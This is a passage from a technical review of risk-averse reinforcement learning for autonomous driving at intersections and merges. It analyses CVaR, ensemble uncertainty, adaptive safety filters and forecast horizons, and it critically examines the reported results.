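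Unless Cheng and colleagues modified SUMO or added such a device, their aggressive and cautious drivers differ only in the minimum gap, by one metre. At 15 m/s with SUMO's default time gap of one second, IDM's desired distance to a car moving at the same speed is 16.6 m for an aggressive driver and 17.6 m for a cautious one, or 6% more. Averaged over the whole mix, the minimum gap is 2.32 m in cautious traffic and 1.82 m in aggressive traffic.

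Half a metre seems too little to explain why UAMP's travel time rose by 83% from one mix to the other. Something else may have differed between the runs, or the averages may come from too few episodes to be stable. The results of a traffic-density test raise the same doubts, because all three methods took less time at 1,200 vehicles an hour than at 800, although heavier traffic should have slowed them. The three-lane results also differ between tests. UAMP took 31.6 steps in the first comparison but 14.0 in medium traffic in the density test, and its lead over rMAPPO shrank from 36% to 5%. None of the densities produced a travel time above 22.3 steps, so the first comparison must have used a different set-up.

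SUMO has settings that would make drivers more aggressive toward a merging car. They control how willing a driver is to change lanes to help others, how small a gap the driver will accept, and how impatience grows after a long wait. The three styles don't vary any of these settings, so an "aggressive" driver in these tests follows slightly closer than a cautious one but is just as willing to move over and make room.

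## Penalising the worst outcomes: a risk-averse policy at intersections

UAMP learns caution by allowing for errors in a forecast of what each driver will do. A policy can also learn caution without such a forecast, by learning how much each action's results vary and judging actions by their bad results. In September 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues described a system that does this, RUDC, in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, and tested it at simulated intersections without traffic lights.

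### Learning the spread of returns

Ordinary Q-learning estimates one number for each action, its average return. *Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the probabilities of all the returns that an action may lead to. An action that always earns 4 and one that earns 10 or −2 with equal probability have the same average, and only a distributional method can tell them apart. If $Z(s,a)$ is the random return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, the learning rule is

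$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}r(s,a)+\gamma Z(s',a')$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and the symbol $\overset{D}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution.

Most such methods describe the distribution by its *quantiles*. The 0.1-quantile is the value that the return falls below one time in ten. A network learns it by training with a loss that penalises an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The estimate therefore settles where nine returns in ten exceed it.

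Another driver's hidden intent widens this distribution. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) gives the example of a truck waiting to cross while a car approaches slowly from the west. The car in front of the approaching car has just turned off, and a car this slow usually turns off too. The learned distribution for "go" therefore consists mostly of good returns, with a small share of negative ones from cases where the car drives straight on. The network learned this without labels for whether cars turned or went straight.

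### The worst tenth of outcomes

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average of the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ is the $\tau$-quantile of the return. In the earlier merge, the other driver yields with probability 0.95, so the worst tenth of outcomes for "go" consists of the 5% in which the driver refuses and another 5% in which the driver yields. The CVaR of "go" at the 10% level is $(0.05\times(-100)+0.05\times10)/0.1=-45$. The CVaR is $(0.05\times2+0.05\times8)/0.1=5$ for edging forward and 4 for waiting.

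| Level $\alpha$ | Go | Wait | Edge forward | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | 4.5 | 4 | 7.7 | edge forward |
| 50% | −1 | 4 | 7.4 | edge forward |
| 10% | −45 | 4 | 5 | edge forward |
| 5% | −100 | 4 | 2 | wait |

CVaR equals the average at a level of 100% and the worst case at 5%, which is the probability of a refusal. As the level falls, the choice switches to waiting at 7.5%. Between 5% and 100%, the choice still depends on how likely the car believes the other driver is to yield. At a level of 10%, if the probability of yielding drops to 0.83, refusals fill the whole worst tenth of outcomes. The CVaR of edging forward is then 2, so the car waits.

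CVaR is also the worst-case expected value over an uncertainty set in which an opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$. At the 10% level, the opponent can raise a 5% chance of refusal to 50%, and edging forward is worth $0.5\times2+0.5\times8=5$, as before. But if the learned probability of refusal is 0.1%, the opponent can raise it only to 1%, whatever the true probability is. CVaR therefore gives little protection when the learned probability of the bad outcome is much too low.

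*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tests risk-averse planning in a toy driving task. A short route crosses three hazard cells and ends in a crash in about 27% of drives, while a longer route is safe. The agent plans from a fixed set of recorded data. Once the agent knows the crash probability, optimising CVaR leads it to avoid the short route. When the hazard cells have few records, an agent that treats the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities is unsafe. A 10% risk in each cell would produce the 27% crash rate, and five records of each cell would then include no crashes about one time in five. An agent that kept a set of plausible probabilities for each cell acted safely throughout.

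The designer also has to choose $\alpha$. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, object that existing systems usually fix $\alpha$ or sample it at random during training, then adjust it by hand. Their policy trains with many ways of weighting the quantiles and, once deployed, optimises against the least favourable weighting.

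### Fewer collisions, longer waits

Hoel and colleagues tested each level at an intersection where buildings or other objects hide part of the crossing road. A 12 m truck has to cross, while cars on the other road go straight or turn right. The cars ignore the truck and do not brake for it. Hoel and colleagues chose this setting to produce more collisions and so make the differences between policies clearer. They trained five networks for each level and tested every network on the same 1,000 episodes.

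| Level $\alpha$ in dense traffic | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| 75% | 1.0% | 34.2 s |
| 50% | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| 25% | 0.4% | 40.6 s |
| 10% | 0.2% | 45.0 s |

Lowering the level from 100% to 50% prevented 11 collisions per 1,000 crossings and added 4 seconds to each crossing. Lowering it from 25% to 10% added slightly more time and prevented only about 2. In sparse traffic, each added second prevented far more collisions, because the truck could slow down near the hidden part of the road and stop if a car appeared. There, the 50% level cut the collision rate from 10.8% to 0.1% and lengthened the average crossing from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

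Learning the distribution reduced collisions in dense traffic, even when the policy used only the distribution's average. An ordinary Q-learning agent collided in 4.0% of episodes there, compared with 1.7% for the distributional agent at the 100% level. In sparse traffic, the two agents collided equally often.

Hoel and colleagues show that training a policy to maximise the average and lowering $\alpha$ afterwards can lead to bad choices, so they retrain for every level of $\alpha$. The problem is that the learned distribution describes the future of a car that will keep taking risks. For example, edging forward might look dangerous only because the average-maximising car would later gamble on a gap. A risk-averse car would not take that gamble, so it has no reason to avoid edging forward.

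They also tried a simpler method that needs no retraining. The truck followed the average-maximising policy but stopped before the intersection whenever the variance of the predicted returns exceeded a threshold. One threshold gave a collision rate of 0.2% and a crossing time of 39.2 seconds, which is as safe as the 10% level and nearly 6 seconds faster. The strictest threshold gave no collisions but an average crossing time of 61.2 seconds. In the example with the slow car from the west, the variance was 12.0, so any threshold below that would have stopped the truck before the intersection.

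### Doubt from limited data

None of these measures detects a situation that the policy has never encountered. For driving policies, the idea of using an *ensemble* of networks to measure uncertainty in unfamiliar situations goes back to Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained ten networks on different random selections of the same experience. Each network included a second part with fixed random weights, so that their answers would differ wherever the training data did not make them agree.

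They tested the ensemble on a simulated three-lane highway. In ordinary traffic, the spread of the ten estimates divided by their average settled at about 0.01, so they banned any action for which this ratio exceeded 0.02. If this ruled out every action, the truck braked hard. The ratio was above 0.2 when the truck met an oncoming vehicle, a situation that was not in the training data.

A standard agent did almost as well as the ensemble on the 100 ordinary test episodes, but it crashed into a stationary vehicle because it braked too late. The ensemble would have made the same mistake without the threshold, since it also rated keeping speed as the best action. With the threshold, it braked as soon as the vehicle came within sensor range. The threshold also stopped the ensemble from changing lanes in front of a car travelling at 55 m/s, when no car in training had exceeded 35 m/s. The tests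 with the stationary vehicle and the fast car were individual demonstrations, so they give no failure rates.

The 2021 intersection study tested this more systematically by raising the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 m/s to 25 m/s. Collisions rose steeply without a threshold on disagreement, but with a strict threshold they stayed near zero and time-outs increased instead.

### How RUDC judges an action

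RUDC combines an ensemble with CVaR. Each of its five critics estimates 32 quantiles of the return. The policy learns to maximise the CVaR at the 25% level, averaged over the five critics.

Li, Yu and colleagues split the doubt about an action into two parts. *Epistemic* doubt, $\sigma_{\text{epi}}$, is the standard deviation of the five CVaR estimates. *Aleatoric* doubt, $\sigma_{\text{ale}}$, is the spread of returns within the worst quarter of each critic's distribution, combined over the critics. The total is

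$$\sigma=\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{epi}}^2+\sigma_{\text{ale}}^2}$$

The epistemic part is 1.4 if the critics estimate the CVaR of pulling out at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, and 19.2 if they estimate it at −10, 5, 30, 35 and 40. Both sets average 20, so the two cases count equally in the policy's training objective. The critics' disagreement affects the driving only through a safety filter that checks each action.

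Hidden intent should mostly appear in the aleatoric part, since networks can agree with one another while a driver's intent is still unknown.

Measuring the spread only within the worst quarter of outcomes can reduce the estimated aleatoric uncertainty to zero when a crash is likely. Suppose an action earns 10 if it succeeds and −100 if it ends in a crash. With a 5% chance of a crash, a fifth of the outcomes in the worst quarter are crashes, and the spread is 44. With a 30% chance, every outcome in the worst quarter is a crash, and the spread is zero. The policy will normally avoid such an action because its CVaR is −100, but it may have no better one. An earlier version of the system, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), measured the spread of the whole distribution, which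 would be 24 and 50 in these two cases.

### A safety filter that loosens and tightens

A *control barrier function* $h$ is a number that is positive while a situation is safe and reaches zero at the limit. In RUDC, it is the squared distance to another vehicle minus the square of the smallest distance allowed. The filter limits how fast $h$ may shrink from one step to the next:

$$h(x_{k+1})-h(x_k)\ge-\lambda\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\lambda\le1$$

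Here $x_k$ is the situation at step $k$, and $\lambda$ is the largest fraction by which $h$ may fall in one step. Suppose the smallest allowed distance is 5 m, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. At 15 m, $h$ is 200 and may fall to 180, so the car can close the gap at up to 6.8 m/s. At 7 m, $h$ is 24 and the limit is 1.7 m/s. If the car obeys the rule at every step, $h$ never becomes negative.

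At each step, the filter takes the policy's acceleration and steering and finds the nearest values that satisfy the rule for every nearby vehicle and for the road edges. The rule assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed and direction, which is false when a driver suddenly accelerates. A small network, trained beforehand on random driving, corrects the one-step prediction of $h$.

RUDC then adds a slack term that depends on the doubt $\sigma$. Leaving aside the network's correction, the right-hand side becomes $-\lambda h(x_k)-\delta(\sigma)$. The slack $\delta$ is positive while $\sigma$ is below the 95th percentile of its usual values and negative above it. Beyond the 97.5th percentile, $\delta$ falls twice as steeply.

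The filter is therefore looser than the standard rule in roughly 95% of situations and stricter in the rest. When $h$ is zero, the standard rule forbids any further approach, but the loosened rule allows one. The mathematical guarantee therefore does not cover the system in its usual, looser state, although the smallest allowed distance includes a buffer, so the car can cross that limit without colliding. The filter's strictness depends on the critics' uncertainty, so it also loosens when their estimates are wrong but their uncertainty is low.

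### Results at the intersection

Li, Yu and colleagues tested RUDC in Highway-Env, a lightweight driving simulator, at a crossing of four-lane roads. The standard test has 20 vehicles per kilometre and a random destination for the ego vehicle. The harder one is a left turn across traffic at 30 vehicles per kilometre. The seven comparison methods have similar networks:

- SAC is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and DSAC is its distributional version.
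- The Lagrangian method subtracts a weighted penalty for expected risk, and FAC lets that weight vary with the situation.
- QPSL and USL correct actions that a learned estimate rates as risky.
- Recovery RL hands control to a separate recovery policy when the estimated risk passes a threshold.

RUDC-T and RUDC-E use different versions of the barrier rule. Each cell gives the percentages of episodes that ended in success, freezing (a time-out) and a violation, followed by the average speed in m/s. Violations include breaches of traffic rules as well as collisions, and Li, Yu and colleagues give no separate collision rate.

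| Method | Standard test | Dense left turn |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 75.4 / 3.5 / 21.1; 8.5 | 61.3 / 3.3 / 35.3; 8.7 |
| DSAC | 80.8 / 4.6 / 14.6; 8.3 | 71.3 / 7.1 / 21.6; 7.7 |
| Lagrangian | 74.5 / 13.1 / 12.4; 7.6 | 67.8 / 9.4 / 23.1; 8.1 |
| FAC | 64.4 / 22.1 / 13.6; 6.6 | 56.1 / 21.6 / 22.3; 7.1 |
| QPSL | 77.3 / 0.2 / 22.5; 8.9 | 63.3 / 0.6 / 36.1; 8.4 |
| USL | 88.5 / 0.0 / 11.5; 8.7 | 81.6 / 1.9 / 16.5; 8.4 |
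| Recovery RL | 43.0 / 42.0 / 15.0; 6.5 | 36.9 / 47.3 / 15.8; 5.4 |
| RUDC-T | 92.3 / 3.2 / 4.5; 7.3 | 86.3 / 5.8 / 7.9; 6.7 |
| RUDC-E | 91.7 / 2.9 / 5.8; 7.1 | 87.1 / 4.1 / 8.8; 7.4 |
| RUDC, no filter | 89.4 / 0.1 / 10.1; 7.8 | 83.3 / 1.2 / 15.5; 7.5 |
| Fixed filter (T) | 9.2 / 86.2 / 4.6; 3.8 | 8.5 / 88.1 / 3.4; 3.2 |

In the standard test, RUDC-T had fewer than half the violations of USL, the best of the other methods, and drove 16% more slowly. The figures are averages over three training runs, and Li, Yu and colleagues do not state how many test episodes they used per run. The violation gap in this test is fairly convincing, but in the dense test RUDC's lead of about 5 points in success rate is smaller than the standard deviation of 8.2 points across USL's runs.

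Even without its filter, RUDC succeeded more often than USL. Adding the filter cut violations in the standard test by 5.6 points, but only about half of the avoided violations became successes, and the rest became time-outs.

The last row has nearly the same violation rate as RUDC-T, 4.6% against 4.5%, but a tenth of its success rate. A car that never left the fixed filter's safe limits had little chance to learn how to cross. In the 2025 version, Yu and colleagues put a fixed filter on a policy that had already finished training. Over 200 test episodes for each of three manoeuvres, the car succeeded in 73.3%, collided in 2.8% and froze in 27.8%. With the adaptive filter, it succeeded in 93.2%, collided in 3.7% and froze in 4.7%. (The totals exceed 100% because an episode counts as frozen after 20 seconds, even if the car later crosses or crashes.) The two systems differ in other ways too,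 but the comparison suggests that a rigid filter hurts performance mostly when it is applied during training.

Li, Yu and colleagues also varied the CVaR level from 10% to 100%. The 100% level, which maximises average return, caused more violations, and very low levels made the car freeze, so they chose 25%.

### Denser traffic, the same kind of driver

These tests hardly vary driver intent. All the other cars follow an improved version of IDM that predicts positions two seconds ahead and gives way according to road priority. Their starting speeds are random, between 6 and 10 m/s, and the two tests differ in traffic density and in the ego vehicle's task. Some cars turn, and their destinations are hidden from the ego vehicle. But all the drivers are equally willing to yield, and none ignores priority. The results show that RUDC copes with tighter gaps among drivers who obey the rules.

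Li, Yu and colleagues call the dense left turn a source of out-of-distribution and long-tail events, which are situations unlike the training data or very rare in it. Higher density makes such events more likely, but the study does not count them. Its only clear out-of-distribution test is one run in which three crashed vehicles block the junction. When an oncoming car turned right into the remaining space, total uncertainty rose sharply, the filter tightened, and the ego vehicle braked and crept past. Uncertainty fell, then rose again at another bottleneck in the exit lane, and the car reached its destination. One successful run is too few to estimate a failure rate. Computation took 22 milliseconds per step on average, and never more than 60, on a powerful desktop graphics card.

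### Doubt as a reason to ask for help

Uncertainty estimates can also guide training. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy with camera and laser-scanner input in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. When either kind of uncertainty is high compared with its recent values, a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the scene takes over for five steps. The policy must then drive without help for at least five steps. The rule-based driver is available only in training, for at most a fixed share of the steps.

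At three intersections not used in training, the policy trained with advice had a success rate of 73.5% at 75% of the maximum traffic density, compared with 67.0% for a distributional policy without advice. At full density, the rates were 60.7% and 55.3%. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with three evaluations per run, and the standard deviations are 3 to 7 points, so the gains are probable but not certain. Advice for one step at a time brought no gain. When advice was available for 75% of training instead of 50%, success at full density fell to 47.1%, lower than without advice.

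After training, Abouelazm and colleagues also made the car slow to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. Success at the lower density rose from 73.5% to 76%, so the extra stops at least did not leave the car stuck, though a difference this small could be chance. They varied the other cars' speed, shape and position in the lane, but not the drivers' willingness to yield.

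### Checking the learned spread against what happens

All these systems rely on the assumption that the learned distribution of returns resembles the real one. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested this assumption on simplified Atari games. Prasad trained 33 agents with three distributional methods and looked for moments when neither of the two best actions was better at every quantile of the learned distributions, so a CVaR rule could choose differently from the average rule. Prasad then restarted the game from each moment 2,000 times per action and compared the real returns with the learned ones.

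The restarts refuted between 40% and 95% of the strongest 2% of implied trade-offs, depending on the game and method, and confirmed none. In some Breakout positions the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures gave the same return, yet the network predicted widely spread returns. Acting on CVaR at the 10% level could help or hurt. With one method, CVaR picked the truly safer action in 81% of cases in Breakout, against 44% for the average rule, but in Seaquest it did so in 34% of cases, against 63% for the average rule.

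Two of the remedies that Prasad tried are also parts of RUDC. Training agents to maximise CVaR at the 25% level, the same level RUDC uses, still left 88% to 98% of the strongest trade-offs refuted. An ensemble of five networks reduced the refuted share from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix.

The games may be a harsh test because their actions seldom differ much in real risk. In a control game with gambles of known size, the same audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs, so these networks can learn risk when it is present and visible. An intersection with hidden traffic has plenty of real risk, and in the 2021 study collisions fell steadily as $\alpha$ fell. This is some evidence that the learned distributions were useful there, although a policy that drives more slowly for any reason may also collide less.

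Li, Yu and colleagues compared policies by their outcomes and did not check the critics' distributions against repeated runs. A driving simulator would allow that check, but each restart would have to randomly draw the other drivers' intents again. Prasad's first audit copied the game's random-number generator along with the rest of the state, so every restart produced the same future and all the predicted risk wrongly appeared to be false.

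## What changes when a policy looks further ahead

RUDC's critics evaluate an action using rewards many steps ahead, while its safety filter checks only the next step. Researchers call both distances a "horizon", and some also use the word for the length of a simulated test drive. The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead a system forecasts other vehicles, the *reward horizon* is how far ahead a policy gives weight to rewards, and the *episode length* is how long the simulated drive lasts.

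A single system can use different lengths of time for forecasting, training and testing. *Dream to Drive with Predictive Individual World Model* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy for a real junction. The policy forecasts other cars 2 seconds ahead and practises on imagined drives of 1.5 seconds. In each test, the ego vehicle replaces a recorded car, and the test lasts as long as that car was in the scene.

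The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the reward horizon, which is usually measured in steps as $1/(1-\gamma)$, the sum of the weights on all future rewards. In Bouton and colleagues' merging task, $\gamma=0.95$ gives 20 steps of half a second, or 10 seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the same discount factor gives only 2 seconds.

A short reward horizon makes a policy hasty. Suppose the merging car can go now, with a collision risk of $p$, or wait 10 seconds for a gap that is sure to be safe. The reward is +1 for merging and −1 for a collision, so going now is worth about $1-2p$. With a short horizon, waiting is worth 0.36, and the car goes whenever $p$ is below 32%. With $\gamma=0.99$, waiting is worth 0.82, and the car goes only if $p$ is below 9%. *MILER* (2026), a system for driving over unstructured terrain, uses a discount factor of 1 to prevent hasty driving. A policy trained this way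 may learn never to move, so MILER's training starts with milder penalties for collisions and rough driving and raises them gradually.

### Longer tests, lower collision-free rates

Episode length changes the score even if the policy stays the same. If the chance of a collision is $h$ in each second, the share of episodes without one after $T$ seconds is

$$S(T)=(1-h)^T$$

With $h=0.001$, the collision-free rate is 99.0% after 10 seconds and 94.2% after 60 seconds. A policy that scores 97% in 10-second tests therefore has about three times the collision risk per second of one that scores 94% in 60-second tests. Time limits in the studies described here range from 10 seconds in Deception Game to 50 seconds in Bouton and colleagues' merge, so their collision-free rates can't be ranked.

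The formula assumes the risk is the same in every second. At a junction, most of the risk comes in the few seconds of crossing, so dividing by time would make a car look safer if it waited half a minute first. Collisions per junction crossed would be a fairer measure there.

Longer tests can also reveal differences between policies that short ones miss. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several policies on single junctions and on a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway. On a left turn in light traffic, a standard policy collided in 1% of episodes and the paper's own policy in 2%, which is no real difference given the spread between training runs. On the long route, the rates were 25% and 6%. The standard policy must also have faced harder situations on the long route, since at a 1% risk per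 junction it would take about 29 junctions to reach a 25% collision rate.

In an *open-loop* test, a model plans a path for a recorded scene, and a program checks whether the path would hit anything. The car never drives the path, so it can't correct it. The equivalent of episode length is how far into the plan the program checks. In *Hidden Hazards* (2026), plans made from undamaged camera images collided in 16.1% of scenes, but 96.3% of first contacts came more than 3 seconds into the plan. A check that stopped at 3 seconds would have found collisions in only about 0.6% of scenes.

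Averaging the collision rate over several time horizons also lowers it. *FactorDrive* (2026) reports a rate of 0.24% at 3 seconds for a model without its added reasoning step, but an average of 0.12% over all the horizons it checked. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026), the baseline's collision rate climbed steeply at 5 and 6 seconds. Requiring each planned path to follow a simple model of how a car steers cut the average collision rate over 4 to 6 seconds by 55.5%.

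### Why a longer forecast helps, then hurts

A longer forecast gives the car more time to brake. At speed $v$, a car that learns of a conflict $t$ seconds ahead has a distance $vt$ to stop in, so it must decelerate at $v/(2t)$. At 15 m/s, it must brake at 7.5 m/s² with 1 second of warning, which is an emergency stop, but at 3.75 m/s² with 2 seconds and 1.9 m/s² with 4.

Looking further ahead also makes the forecast less precise. If another driver may speed up or slow down by 2 m/s², the driver's position is uncertain by 1 m either way after 1 second, 4 m after 2 seconds and 16 m after 4. The uncertainty grows with the square of the time, while the benefit of each extra second shrinks. The number of possible intents also grows, as in Börve, Murgovski and Laine's tree of 128 futures, and a car that must stay clear of every future will often wait.

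An early study, *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (Tram, Batkovic and colleagues, 2019), combined a Q-learning policy with a planner that looks 3.3 seconds ahead, the change of controller described earlier from Tram's thesis. The policy decides whether to go, give way or follow a particular car, and the planner works out a speed profile for that decision. If every profile leads to a predicted collision, the policy receives a penalty immediately instead of only after a crash. Training levelled off after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 40,000 for the older controller. Even a crude forecast can therefore speed up learning, since this one assumed that every other car would hold its speed and the simulated drivers did not.

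Tram and colleagues concluded that the horizon mostly affected training time and also made the policy more conservative. They inferred the added caution from the share of failures that were collisions, which fell from 93% to 76% on a route with two crossings. The policy clearly crashed less, with collisions falling from 8.5% to 3.6% of all episodes. But time-outs rose only from 0.6% to 1.2%, which is little evidence that it waited more. If these rates come from 300 episodes, as the success curves do, the rise in time-outs is one or two episodes.

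The experiments did not vary the horizon, and the new planner also differed from the old controller in considering several cars at once. The reward encouraged waiting too. A time-out earned 0.5, a crossing earned 1 and a collision earned −1. Ignoring comfort and discounting, waiting therefore scored higher on average than crossing when the collision risk was above 25%.

*Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicle Using Iterative Reward Prediction in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, 2024) uses forecasts of other cars only during training. Park replaced part of the estimated future value in the critic's training target with rewards calculated from the forecast positions of all the cars. In a lane-following test with other traffic, this cut the collision rate from 43.0% to 16.8%. The rate fell to 8.4% when the policy picked a new goal at each forecast step instead of keeping its first one, and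 to 5.8% when the cars' outlines also grew with each step to allow for growing error. These are the best scores each method reached during training, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more, but the first two drops are too large to be explained by this.

### Which forecast length worked best

Gao and colleagues varied the prediction horizon. Their *world model*, a network that learns to simulate traffic, keeps a separate internal state for each nearby car. It learns these states by forecasting the paths of the policy's car and the five nearest cars, so each state must capture what a driver is about to do. They then train the policy in the simulated traffic. The policy controls only its car's speed along a recorded route, while every other car replays its recorded path.

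The researchers tested forecasts of 1 to 4 seconds. Success was high at 2, 2.5 and 3 seconds. It was lower at 1 and 1.5 seconds, which they consider too short to show a driver's intentions, and lower again at 3.5 and 4 seconds, when the forecasts differed greatly from what the cars did. They chose 2 seconds.

On 156 recordings not used in training, the 2-second policy succeeded in 74.8% of episodes, collided in 23.9% and timed out in 1.3%. DreamerV3, a general-purpose world-model method, succeeded in 56.0%, collided in 32.1% and timed out in 12.0%. A policy that chose its speeds at random succeeded in 41.7%, which means many of these recordings are easy. The best forecast length may differ in reactive traffic, where a driver's position in three seconds depends partly on the ego vehicle's next move.

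In *OWMDrive* (2026), a planner that uses forecasts of the whole scene kept improving as the forecasts lengthened to 3 seconds. Its collision rate was 0.08% with no forecast, 0.07% with 1 second, 0.06% with 2 and 0.05% with 3. That is a drop of only three plans in 10,000, so the fall in average path error, from 0.57 m to 0.25 m, is better evidence that the forecasts helped. Gao and colleagues saw performance drop beyond 3 seconds, a range *OWMDrive* did not test.

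*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) found a similar peak with simulated robots moving over flat and uneven ground. A 25-step safety forecast gave the most consistent results. With a 1-step forecast, the robots succeeded less often under strong disturbances. A 50-step forecast could make them too cautious, which lowered their return and sometimes their success rate.

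Hu, Hu and colleagues let the length vary from moment to moment. Their world model looks ahead

$$m^*=\big\lfloor\mathrm{clip}(m_{\text{base}}-u\,\sigma,\;m_{\min},\;m_{\max})\big\rfloor$$

steps, where $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty, $u$ is a sensitivity setting, and the clip keeps the result between a minimum and a maximum. With a base of 8 steps and $u=10$, for example, an uncertainty of 0.2 gives 6 steps and an uncertainty of 0.6 gives 2. This prevents errors from building up when the model is in unfamiliar territory. It is less suitable when the uncertainty is about whether a driver will yield, because a short forecast ends before the two possibilities separate. The system also treats other cars as closer than they are when uncertainty is high, and in such cases that margin has to do most of the work.

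### Forecasting the next violation

A network can forecast how soon the ego vehicle will get into trouble, rather than where other cars will be. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) introduced this *steps-to-cost* forecast to counter the excessive caution that can develop when penalties early in training make every situation look dangerous. In the paper's small grid world surrounded by water, an ordinary agent learned to shuttle between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. An agent that also received its distance to the nearest water learned to reach the goal.

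Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested the idea on recorded traffic in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (December 2025). After each training drive, their program labels every step with the number of steps until the next violation, meaning a collision or leaving the road. Labels are capped at 60 and grouped in pairs, giving 30 bins. If a car leaves the road at step 100, step 95 gets the label 5, and step 20 gets the maximum of 60. A network learns to predict the probability of each bin from the current observation, and the policy receives these probabilities as extra inputs. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in Gao and colleagues' simulator, the forecast covers 6 seconds.

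Predicting a full set of probabilities separates the case where a driver yields from the case where the driver doesn't, as the learned distributions of returns do. But the labels also depend on how the ego vehicle drove. A dangerous situation looks safe if past versions of the policy always braked in time. When a drive ends without a violation, all its later steps get the label 60, even those only a second before the end. After a time-out, nobody knows what would have happened next, so the network may learn to underestimate the risk.

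Keswani and Bhattacharyya added the forecast to five algorithms that maximise reward while trying to keep a safety cost below a limit. They used two collections of recorded traffic, Waymo's motion dataset and the Boston part of nuPlan, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test scenarios from each. A driving simulator recreated the scenarios with cars that react to the ego vehicle. Each step in which the ego vehicle collides or is off the road adds 2 to the cost. The arrows in the table go from the result without the forecast to the result with it.

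| Algorithm | Waymo success | Waymo cost | nuPlan success | nuPlan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.90 | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.67 → 0.92 | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.92 → 0.74 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

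The forecast helped more often than it hurt, but only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. Keswani and Bhattacharyya mark seven changes in success rate as statistically significant, of which four are gains and three are losses. Their significance test compares the same 1,000 scenarios with and without the forecast and does not account for differences between training runs, although they trained each agent four times.

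The figures give little information about how the agents handle other drivers. Success means reaching the destination, and the cost counts collisions and leaving the road together, so there is no separate collision rate. On Waymo, the success rate and the share of scenarios in which the car left the road add up to between 1.01 and 1.04 for all ten agents. This suggests that nearly every failure was a car leaving the road, and that a car could collide and still count as successful. With the forecast, TRPO-PID's success rate rose from 0.67 to 0.92 while its share of off-road drives fell from 36% to 12%, so the forecast seems mainly to have kept that car on the road.

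On the dataset the agents had not trained on, the forecast raised the success rate in five of ten comparisons. For PPO-Lagrangian trained on Waymo and tested on nuPlan, the forecast lowered the cost from 2.85 to 1.61, but the success rate fell from 0.65 to 0.49 and the share of the route completed fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested only a 60-step horizon. They chose it because, they write, Mani and colleagues had shown that longer horizons predict violations better. In Mani and colleagues' test, which used a simpler driving simulation, success and cost improved up to about 50 steps, levelled off and then got slightly worse. Mani and colleagues suggest that the longer forecast may have given the policy too many extra inputs. A horizon of 60 steps is therefore past the point where they stopped seeing gains, and they used 40 steps for driving.

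### How far the car plans to drive

A model's planned path can be long in seconds or in metres, and the distance in metres may matter more for collisions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) compared six released driving models on recorded street scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. All six planned 2.5 seconds ahead, and Yang and colleagues measured how far each model planned to drive in that time, as a multiple of the distance the human driver covered. They also erased the pedestrian from the images and ran each model again to get a new plan. The collision columns give the percentage of plans that would have hit the pedestrian when the models received a starting speed of 8 m/s.

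| Model | Planned distance (human = 1) | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1 | 29.8 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5 | 36.6 |

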